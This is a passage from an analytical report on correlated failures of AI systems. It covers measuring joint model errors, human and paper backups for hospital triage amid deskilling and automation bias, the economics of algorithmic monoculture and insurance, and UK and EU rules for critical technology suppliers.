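To measure joint failure, they take the cases where at least one of two models was wrong and calculate the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They correct this share for chance with the same formula as Goel and colleagues, so a score of 0 means no more joint failure than expected by chance. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and err independently, both are wrong in about 11% of the cases where at least one is. If other models' wrong answers match half the time, the expected share is half of that, about 5.6%, and an observed share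 of 15% would give a score of about 0.10.

The table shows how well each distance predicted this score, averaged over the ten tests. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that, without exception, the further apart a pair was, the less it failed together, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Distance between two models | Held constant | Rank correlation with joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in meaning | Accuracy | −0.02 |
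| Compression, uncorrected | Accuracy | +0.10 |
| Compression, order only | Accuracy | −0.15 |
| Compression, order only | Accuracy and meaning | −0.22 |

Difference in meaning predicted almost nothing about joint failure. The corrected compression distance was a better predictor. With accuracy and meaning held constant, its correlation with joint failure was negative on all ten tests, with a 95% interval for the average of −0.31 to −0.12. The average joint failure score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. But without the correction, more distant pairs tended to fail together more, so a buyer who used the uncorrected distance to choose the most distant pair of models might do worse than by choosing at random.

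The relationship is weak, even if it is real. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank that remains after allowing for accuracy and meaning, so it is little use for judging any particular pair.

The result also depends on how the analysis controls for accuracy. Tieman and Markou used accuracy ranks. When they instead assumed a linear relationship with accuracy, and did not hold meaning constant, the correlation was only −0.03. They give reasons for preferring ranks, but a result that nearly disappears under another common method needs to be repeated on other models.

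The correction for chance accounts for tempting wrong answers but not for questions that are hard for every model, so two models can score above zero without sharing a flaw. This matters less when comparing one pair of models with another, since all the models answered the same questions.

Tieman and Markou point out further limits. They studied pairs, so they don't know whether choosing distant models would make a larger group more reliable. They only observed existing models, so something else could cause the differences in both text and failure. Different compression programs ranked a small sample of the models similarly, but Tieman and Markou did not repeat the failure analysis with those programs. Their comparison with meaning may also be a little unfair to embeddings, because they used a small embedding model and a better one might predict more.

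### What a buyer could measure now

A hospital with its own patient records can measure how often two models fail together without a theory of why the models differ. It can run both on past cases whose right answers it knows, and count how many of the first model's mistakes the second also makes.

Estimating what share of the main model's mistakes the backup also makes requires many cases. If the main model is wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 cases will contain about 20 mistakes. If the backup makes 8 of those 20, the best estimate is that it shares 40% of the main model's mistakes, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Estimating it to within about 10 percentage points would take roughly 4,600 cases.

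Compression could be useful earlier, when a buyer is deciding which pairs of models to test. Twenty candidate models make 190 possible pairs, too many to test thoroughly. The buyer could use the corrected distance, together with each model's accuracy, as a rough filter, though nobody has shown that this leads to better choices.

To measure shared outages, the hospital can check each service every minute and record when both are down. It should keep this record separate from the record of mistakes. Suppose two suppliers each have half of the capacity, and when one is down, the other is also down 10% of the time. By the Leinster–Cobbold measure with q = 2, they count as 1.82 suppliers for outages. If each supplier's model also makes 40% of the other's mistakes, they count as only 1.43 suppliers for medical judgement. Averaging the two numbers would hide the lower diversity in medical judgement,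 which matters more for patients.

### The next shared cause

Even a long record of past failures can be a poor guide to future ones. If a hospital has had no joint outage in 1,000 days, the true rate could still be about one a year. That estimate also holds only if conditions stay the same, but suppliers keep changing their models, cloud providers and contracts.

Investors have the same difficulty when they use past price movements to choose shares that won't all fall together. Stirling calls the assumptions behind such calculations "sometimes heroic". American farmers could not have predicted the 1970 corn blight from earlier harvest records. Similarly, a log of Claude's outages up to May 2026 would have contained nothing like the government order that suspended Anthropic's newest models in June.

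Distances based on what suppliers have in common are more subjective than failure counts, but they can include a cause of failure that has not occurred yet. Before June 2026, a hospital could have given two American vendors a short distance for "government that could order a shutdown" if it had thought to include that factor.

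## Whether people and older methods can still take over when AI fails

A nurse with a paper form differs from a triage model more than another company's model does, by almost any measure. But that difference is of little use in a backup if the nurses are out of practice, have adopted the model's mistakes, or are too few to handle the number of callers.

### A degenerate design for triage

Some hospitals already use AI for triage that nurses could do instead. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* describes a system that nine emergency departments in Shanghai were piloting in 2025. The system takes a patient's vital signs from the hospital's records, analyses the main complaint, and recommends one of four urgency levels to the nurse.

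A hospital that wanted a degenerate backup for such a system would look for people and tools that already have other work:

| Backup | How it sorts patients | Its work on ordinary days | What could stop it along with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward nurses trained in triage | Questions, examination and experience | Care of ward patients | An epidemic that fills the wards too |
| Rule-based software | Fixed limits for pulse, breathing and so on | Alerts when a ward patient gets worse | A failure of the records system |
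| Paper forms | A list of questions that a nurse works through | Training new staff | A shortage of nurses |

Unlike these backups, a second model can take every call at once, but it may share the first model's cloud, training data and instructions. Nurses share none of these, and staff from other departments can take over some of their work to free them for triage, an example of networked buffering.

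The nurses' daily work won't necessarily keep them ready to take over, because they can be excellent on the wards and still be out of practice at triage. The hospital has to keep them using the skill that overlaps with the AI's, which is triage.

### The Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the large bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

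In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and the date of each examination then determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association between the AI's introduction and lower detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

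AI may not be the cause, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel would help to settle this, but the researchers had none.

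*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that other measures of detection did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is strongest for advanced adenomas, where the average number found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). It is weaker for adenomas overall, because the average fell from 0.54 to 0.43 and the study may have been too small to confirm the drop.

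The results with AI are also puzzling, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a lower share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. A change in the patients, a faster pace of work, or a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for would each lower detection both with and without AI.

### Studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, counted the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

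| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. A large loss is unlikely, but the trial could have missed a moderate one, since the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. AI also didn't raise the experienced doctors' detection rate, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

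The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. But that would be little help to a hospital during an outage. An outage interrupts regular use of AI, as the AI-free days did in Poland, and it usually lasts hours, which is too short for doctors to regain a skill that takes a few weeks of practice to return.

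Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after doctors began using AI. However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

New staff may never learn to work without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked on 12 problems with AI help and then continued without it. They solved fewer of the later problems, and gave up on more of them, than people who had never had help. But in *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees who had practised stitching with AI guidance did better than the control group even in tests without the guidance.

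The kind of help may explain the difference. A trainee who follows a guide still has to make every stitch, while someone who gets an answer from a chatbot may not practise at all. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a similar contrast in school mathematics, where unrestricted AI lowered pupils' later unaided scores, but a tutor that gave more structured help largely avoided the harm. The paper cautions that experiments like these don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

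### When people adopt the model's mistakes

A skilled nurse may still fail to correct the model after seeing its wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

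| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The effect may be smaller in practice, because real systems err much less often than the suggestions in this experiment did, and no patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' ratings. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

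AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but it is close to the hospital's worst case, in which the model classifies an emergency as routine.

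Suppose the triage model misses 5% of emergencies and a nurse checks every patient. If nurses working alone catch 71% of the emergencies that the model misses, both miss 1.45% of all emergencies. If nurses who have seen the model's answer catch only 39%, both miss about 3%. That is about twice as many missed emergencies, even though the nurses have the same training in both cases.

Teaching staff about AI doesn't fully stop faulty AI advice from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Physicians given sound AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with serious errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. A course may still help somewhat, but the trial couldn't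 test this because it had no untrained group.

AI advice can also suppress the doubts that would make a nurse call a doctor. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, chosen so that the AI's answers were almost always wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 3%.

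### Do people fail on different cases?

Even people who never see the AI's answer make some of the same mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. Its figures imply that people working alone were right in about 73% of the cases that the AI got right, but in only about 57% of those it got wrong. Some cases are hard for both, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict. People would still have caught enough of the AI's errors to be a useful check, if they judge independently.

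Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that preserves this independence. A person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer, and if they disagree, a second person decides. On average, this procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who were given the AI's advice.

The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. People who had formed their own correct judgement before seeing wrong advice kept it 80% of the time. A hospital might therefore do better with this procedure while its AI works normally, but worse after a faulty update. If triage resembled these datasets, the hospital would also need a second person for 22% to 49% of cases.

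Telling staff to distrust the model is too crude a remedy, because they may also reject its correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was wrong in 25% of trials. People rejected 39% of its wrong advice but also 28% of its right advice, so they were correct about 64% of the time. They would have been correct 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

People need to learn when the model is wrong, and experience alone may not teach them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a model that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right, unless people were told the correct answers. A triage nurse, for example, may never hear what happened to a patient who went home. Telling nurses what happened to their patients would be a fairly cheap improvement.

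Other models can help as well. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT, again with errors in half the cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. So a second model may be worth buying even for a hospital that relies on nurses as its backup, because it can flag when they need to look harder.

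### Too few people for the work

Nurses have 3 to 5 minutes to assess each patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. At four minutes each, one nurse can assess 15 patients an hour. If a hospital's AI phone line answers 120 callers an hour, replacing it would take eight nurses working without pause, or about eleven if they are busy only 75% of the time. With three nurses working without pause, the queue would grow by 75 callers an hour and reach 225 after a three-hour outage.

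How short-staffed a hospital or clinic is when AI fails depends on what the AI was doing. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites a Chinese emergency department where AI cut triage time by 23%. Without it, the same nurses would triage about 23% fewer patients an hour, which is manageable. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. A clinic that had cut its staff to match could read only 56% of its mammograms without AI.

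The nurses would also make mistakes. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* cites rates of wrong triage between 14.5% and 33%, even with standard triage scales. A tired nurse with a long queue may do worse.

Hospitals have returned to paper on a large scale. In February 2024, an attack spread through software that Romanian hospitals used for admissions, test results and medicines, and more than 100 hospitals had to disconnect from the internet. *How 100 hospitals switched to pen and paper* (Tidy, 2026) describes how staff at one Bucharest hospital registered patients offline, in spreadsheets and other tools, and got laboratory results on paper. While offline, the hospital could not have reached a second AI model in the cloud. Some doctors said it helped that Romania had gone digital fairly recently, so the same recovery may be harder for staff who have never worked on paper.

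Other hospitals stayed open by working on paper, but they couldn't provide all their usual care. DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) reports that the emergency room stayed open while staff worked on paper, but critical patients had to go elsewhere. A New Hampshire hospital diverted ambulances and postponed elective care during an outage the next month, according to DysruptionHub's *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026). There seem to be no public figures for how many patients any of these hospitals treated per hour, so nobody can say what share of the normal workload staff can handle on paper. Diversion also works only if neighbouring hospitals haven't lost the same AI service.

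### Practising without AI

The usual proposal is for staff to practise without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. They cite no trial showing that such practice preserves skill. In their reply, the Polish researchers call their study hypothesis-generating and mention research in aviation, where heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. That research is evidence that the problem exists in another field, but it doesn't show that practice solves it.

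The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that drills would preserve doctors' skills. Its doctors did 648 of their 1,382 later colonoscopies without AI, which is far more practice than any hospital would schedule as a drill. If AI did reduce their skill, working without it almost half the time was not enough to prevent that. Drills might work better if they included feedback, which the AI-free days were not designed to give.

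Drills also take staff time, and they can harm patients where AI does better than people alone. One eight-hour shift a month without the AI line would take 64 hours of nurses' time at 120 callers an hour. In the Swedish trial, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, so a clinic that screened 1,000 women without AI for practice might miss one or two more cancers.

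A safer way to practise is to have nurses record their own urgency level before they see the model's. This would let them practise on real patients while the model still checked for missed emergencies. It takes more time per patient, though, and doesn't train nurses to cope with a full queue. The hospital could train them for that by simulating a busy morning with past cases whose outcomes it knows, which would also measure how accurate they are under pressure.

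Rotation spreads the skill more widely. If 20 ward nurses each did one four-hour triage shift a fortnight, they would supply 40 hours of triage a week, about one full-time post. Some of that time is recovered because they are treating real patients, but the wards have to manage without them, and two shifts a month may be too few to stay good at triage. The hospital could check whether two are enough by testing the nurses on the same past cases before and after a few months of rotation.

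Older software needs upkeep as well, because its rules must be updated when medical guidelines change and it must stay connected to patient records. The hospital could run it in the background on every patient and have a nurse review cases that it rates as more urgent than the model does. Staff would then notice if it stopped working, and it would be useful even before an outage. Since it may depend on the same records system as the model, the hospital still needs paper forms and nurses who have filled them in before.

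## Who pays for spare capacity and variety

A hospital pays for its own reserved capacity, second model and triage practice, but it doesn't get all of the benefit. When its triage fails, ambulances go to neighbouring hospitals, so those hospitals benefit from its backup too. If every hospital considers only its own benefit, together they will buy less protection than is best for all of them.

When organisations choose their systems separately, they can also end up with too little variety, even if every system works as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for employers who choose between a shared algorithm and their own judgement.

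### When everyone uses the better algorithm

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm's ranking. The two evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

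Suppose two hospitals each want to hire a nurse, and the pool contains one excellent nurse and hundreds of ordinary ones. Each hospital's own evaluator ranks the excellent nurse first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise they rank her so far down that neither hospital hires her. The table shows a hospital's chance of hiring her:

| This hospital uses | If the other uses its own evaluator | If the other uses the algorithm |
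|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| The algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

For example, suppose a hospital uses its own evaluator and its rival uses the algorithm. The hospital's evaluator identifies the excellent nurse half the time, but 35% of the time the rival has already hired her, so the hospital's chance of hiring her is 0.5 × 0.65, or 32.5%.

Each hospital does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it, and one of them hires the excellent nurse 70% of the time. If both used their own evaluators, the figure would be 75%, because two independent evaluators both miss her 25% of the time. It would be highest, at 85%, if one hospital used the algorithm and the other its own evaluator. But that arrangement won't last, because the hospital without the algorithm can raise its own chance of hiring her from 32.5% to 35% by switching.

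Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for evaluators of any accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. To state one of them, let π and σ be two independent rankings of equal accuracy, let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the applicants that π ranks first and second, and let σ₁ be the value of the one that σ ranks first. The condition is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.

One condition is that even when two rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The firm that hires second therefore does better by hiring the top candidate from a fresh ranking than by taking the runner-up from its rival's. The other condition is that this firm does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then tends to leave better candidates available.

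The proof begins with an algorithm that is no more accurate than the evaluators. If one firm uses it, the other does better with its own evaluator. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the other firm would do equally well either way. In the example, this happens when the algorithm finds the excellent nurse two-thirds of the time. Either choice then gives the firm a one-third chance of hiring that nurse, compared with 37.5% if neither firm used the algorithm. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm prefers to use it, but both are still worse off than if neither did.

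In this example, both hospitals adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only when it finds the excellent nurse 67% to 75% of the time. Above 75%, they do better when both use it than when neither does. This fits Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, in which the newest models' accuracy outweighed their correlated errors.

### How much is lost

Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples show small losses. In one case with two firms and three applicants, the total value of the people hired was about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four applicants, each firm got a value of about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it.

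The loss disappears in Plackett–Luce, a common model of ranking. Once the top applicant is taken, the next name on the shared list is on average exactly as good as the first name on a fresh list. A second ranking therefore adds no benefit, and every firm should use the most accurate one. With a different type of ranking error and 15 applicants, a firm did better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

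The result also depends on competition for the same applicants, since only one hospital can hire the excellent nurse. Triage involves no such competition, because two hospitals can both correctly recognise a heart attack. The paper's result therefore doesn't apply to a shared triage model, though hospitals still have a reason to avoid one because both could fail at once.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) calculated that when each firm chooses for itself, the total value of the people hired is never less than half of the best possible total (this is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon, who wrote the earlier paper). The result holds for any number of firms and of shared or private rankings. They find this reassuring, though losing half would be serious. They can approach that worst case only with an artificial example.

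Their guarantee requires that a ranking be at least as likely to put any two applicants in the right order as in the wrong one. A biased algorithm can violate this requirement. If the right order is sometimes only half as likely as the wrong one, the guarantee weakens from a half to a fifth of the best total. With unlimited bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The guarantee also assumes that no hire does more harm than good. Without that assumption, Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct cases where the best possible total is positive but the total for firms that share the algorithm is negative.

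Firms can recover some of the loss if they take into account that other firms see the same list. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that total value can improve greatly when firms act strategically on the algorithm's output instead of just following it. For example, a hospital that expects every rival to call the top-ranked nurse might start by calling someone a few places lower.

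### Who benefits from a backup

Outages create a similar gap between what is good for one hospital and what is good for all. Suppose ten hospitals in a region use supplier A's triage system, which has one outage a year. A hospital that is down alone can send patients to its neighbours, so let the harm to each affected hospital equal the number of hospitals down at the same time. When all ten are down, the total harm is 10 × 10, or 100 units.

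One hospital now considers moving to supplier B, which also has one outage a year, but at a different time. The harm to that hospital would fall from 10 units to 1, and the harm to each of the other nine would fall from 10 to 9. Total harm in the region would fall by 18 units, but the hospital that moved would get only 9 units of that benefit. If moving costs the equivalent of 12 units, the hospital will stay with A, although the region would be better off if it moved.

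Economists call the other nine units an externality, a harm or benefit to people who didn't make the decision. Spare copies create one too, because a hospital that stays open thanks to a second server doesn't send its patients to other hospitals.

Companies that compete for customers may have even less incentive to be different. A bank whose payment app fails alone will lose some customers to rivals. It loses less business if every bank's app fails at once, because customers have nowhere to go, although the public suffers more. A bank might therefore feel safest using the same supplier as all its rivals.

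The usual reply is that firms do buy second sources when outages cost them enough. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that Form3, a British payments company, runs its service on several companies' clouds at once. Form3 sells uninterrupted payments, so its customers pay for the extra clouds. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), businesses commonly spread services over several providers to reduce their dependence on any one.

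This reply is right about the losses that a firm bears itself. But a company that uses ChatGPT for writing and Claude for programming may still have no backup for either task. A firm that buys enough protection for its own needs may also buy too little to protect others.

Small groups can sometimes solve this by agreement. The nine hospitals that stay with A each gain one unit when the tenth leaves, so each could pay the tenth a third of a unit to cover its three-unit shortfall. Ten hospitals in one region could plausibly arrange this, perhaps through a shared contract. The thousands of firms that depend on the same cloud would find it much harder, since most of them don't know one another and each could leave the payment to the rest.

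### Why insurance is not enough

An insurer could make the same bargain without the hospitals having to negotiate. If it covered the losses of all ten, it would save 18 units when one moved to supplier B, so it could offer that hospital a discount of more than the 12 units it costs to move. But the insurer would have to know which customers depend on the same suppliers and stay solvent in years when many of them fail together.

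Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance of losing €1 million in a year, so the average loss per customer is €10,000. With 1,000 independent customers, the insurer expects ten claims and will almost never get more than twenty. If the customers would instead all fail together from a single cause, the average loss is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing €1 billion.

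Most real cases lie in between. If each customer's loss has variance σ² and any two losses have correlation ρ, the average loss over n customers has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

As the insurer adds customers, the second term shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays. The table shows the standard deviation of the year's claims, a measure of how much they vary, as a share of the expected claims:

| Customers | If losses are independent | If the correlation is 0.05 |
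|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 243% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 225% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 223% |

Growth makes an insurer much safer if its customers' losses are independent, but if the losses are even slightly correlated, growing from 1,000 customers to 10,000 hardly helps. The insurer then has to hold more money in reserve, charge more, or exclude the losses that are likely to happen at the same time.

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen examined this problem in *The AI Resilience Challenge*, published on 23 November 2026. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes two ways that Zurich and the university think AI losses can spread. One is concentration, in which many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. The other is correlation, in which separate systems fail in similar ways because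 they share data, architecture or decision logic, even without an outage.

Insurers may find correlated failures harder to notice in AI models than in cloud services. A cloud outage is obvious within minutes. But if two hospitals' models, from different vendors, both underestimate the same kind of emergency, the pattern might appear only years later, in complaints and lawsuits.

The study's evidence for this is expert opinion. The St. Gallen researchers held 50 interviews between July and September 2026, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. The joint team then sorted risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far their losses could spread. The zones range from limited, understandable losses, which existing insurance can in principle cover, to systemic losses whose size and causes are hard to determine in advance. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren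 KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that the model is conceptual and gives no failure probabilities. Business Quarter points out that the study doesn't measure how often systemic failures occur or what they cost.

Zurich also has an interest in describing the risk as hard to insure, because that makes it easier to justify higher premiums, more exclusions, or a scheme in which the government pays for the largest losses. It suggests in the report that such losses may need public-private arrangements like those for natural catastrophes and terrorism. Its advice to customers includes mapping their suppliers' suppliers and testing whether they can switch to alternatives, which would reduce Zurich's claims as well as the customers' losses. This doesn't make the warning wrong. Measurements of shared errors between models support part of it, and they are better evidence than the interviews.

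Other insurance businesses make stronger claims. Asia Insurance Review quotes a report by Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, and Armilla, which sells AI insurance. The report says that loss histories and other usual tools become unreliable for systemic AI risk, and asks whether insurers need entirely new methods. Both companies could earn money by supplying such methods.

Insurers have reacted mildly so far. The Zurich report lists rising premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions as possible early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. But Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. Either these insurers consider the risk manageable or they have not yet faced a loss that tests whether it is.

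A public scheme that covered the largest joint losses for free would give firms even less reason to choose an unusual supplier. The government could charge more to firms that depend on the most popular suppliers, but it would need the information about hidden dependencies that private insurers lack.

### What financial authorities require

Financial authorities have gone further than insurers because they can demand information and set rules. In International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*, Nikhil Rathi, head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), justifies this oversight by saying that one failure can reverberate across the financial system when the same providers serve thousands of firms.

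The UK Treasury can designate a supplier to the financial sector as a critical third party. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then set and enforce rules for the supplier, collect information and investigate (HM Treasury, 2024). The regulators can, for example, require suppliers to test severe scenarios, report incidents to the regulators and affected firms, and assess their own resilience, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

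The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover the relevant Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. None of the nine mainly sells AI models, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell them alongside their cloud services. The regulators oversee only specific services, so the regime covers a designated company's models only if they count as part of one of those services.

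In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By mid-November the Treasury had designated the big cloud companies but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

The UK regime mostly follows the argument for relying on a few well-made systems. It tries to make popular suppliers more reliable and leaves customers free to concentrate on them. Financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* stresses that designation isn't the same as authorisation. If customers still treat designation as a mark of quality, they may move to the designated suppliers and increase concentration.

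The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025, works similarly. European supervisors identify critical technology suppliers and examine their governance, risk management and resilience. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services among the designated suppliers. Again, some of these companies sell AI models, but none does so as its main business.

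DORA also requires financial firms to consider supplier variety. Before signing a contract for an important function, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on that supplier or on closely connected ones. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of using different suppliers, but it doesn't have to use them.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the G20 countries, can recommend rules but can't impose them. Its 2024 report on AI in finance treats dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets as separate weaknesses, much as Zurich does. OSFI, Canada's banking supervisor, reports that participants at a workshop named operational resilience as one of five areas where AI could amplify systemic risk.

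| | Copies and spare capacity | Variety | Disparity | Companies that mainly sell AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK regime | Tests the resilience of each designated supplier | Leaves it to customers | Not covered | None designated by 17 November 2026 |
| EU's DORA | Examines the resilience of each designated supplier | Customers must consider it | Partly, through connected suppliers | None among those named above |
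| Financial Stability Board | Recommendations only | Discusses concentration | Discusses common models and data | Discusses them, with no power over them |

Disparity gets the least attention, probably because it is the hardest of these to write into a rule. If a regulator required every bank to have two AI vendors, a bank could choose two that run in the same data centre or make the same mistakes. Two banks could also fail together if they chose the same pair of vendors. To prevent both problems, the regulator would have to judge how different the vendors are and look at the whole market instead of one bank at a time.

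Gathering information about shared suppliers would be a cheaper first step. DORA requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts, and European supervisors used these to begin choosing which suppliers to designate. If the registers list enough of the vendors' own suppliers, supervisors could see when two apparently separate AI services depend on the same data centre and warn the banks that use them. These rules cover finance, so a hospital would benefit only if the supervisors published their findings or if a supplier it shares with the banks became more reliable.
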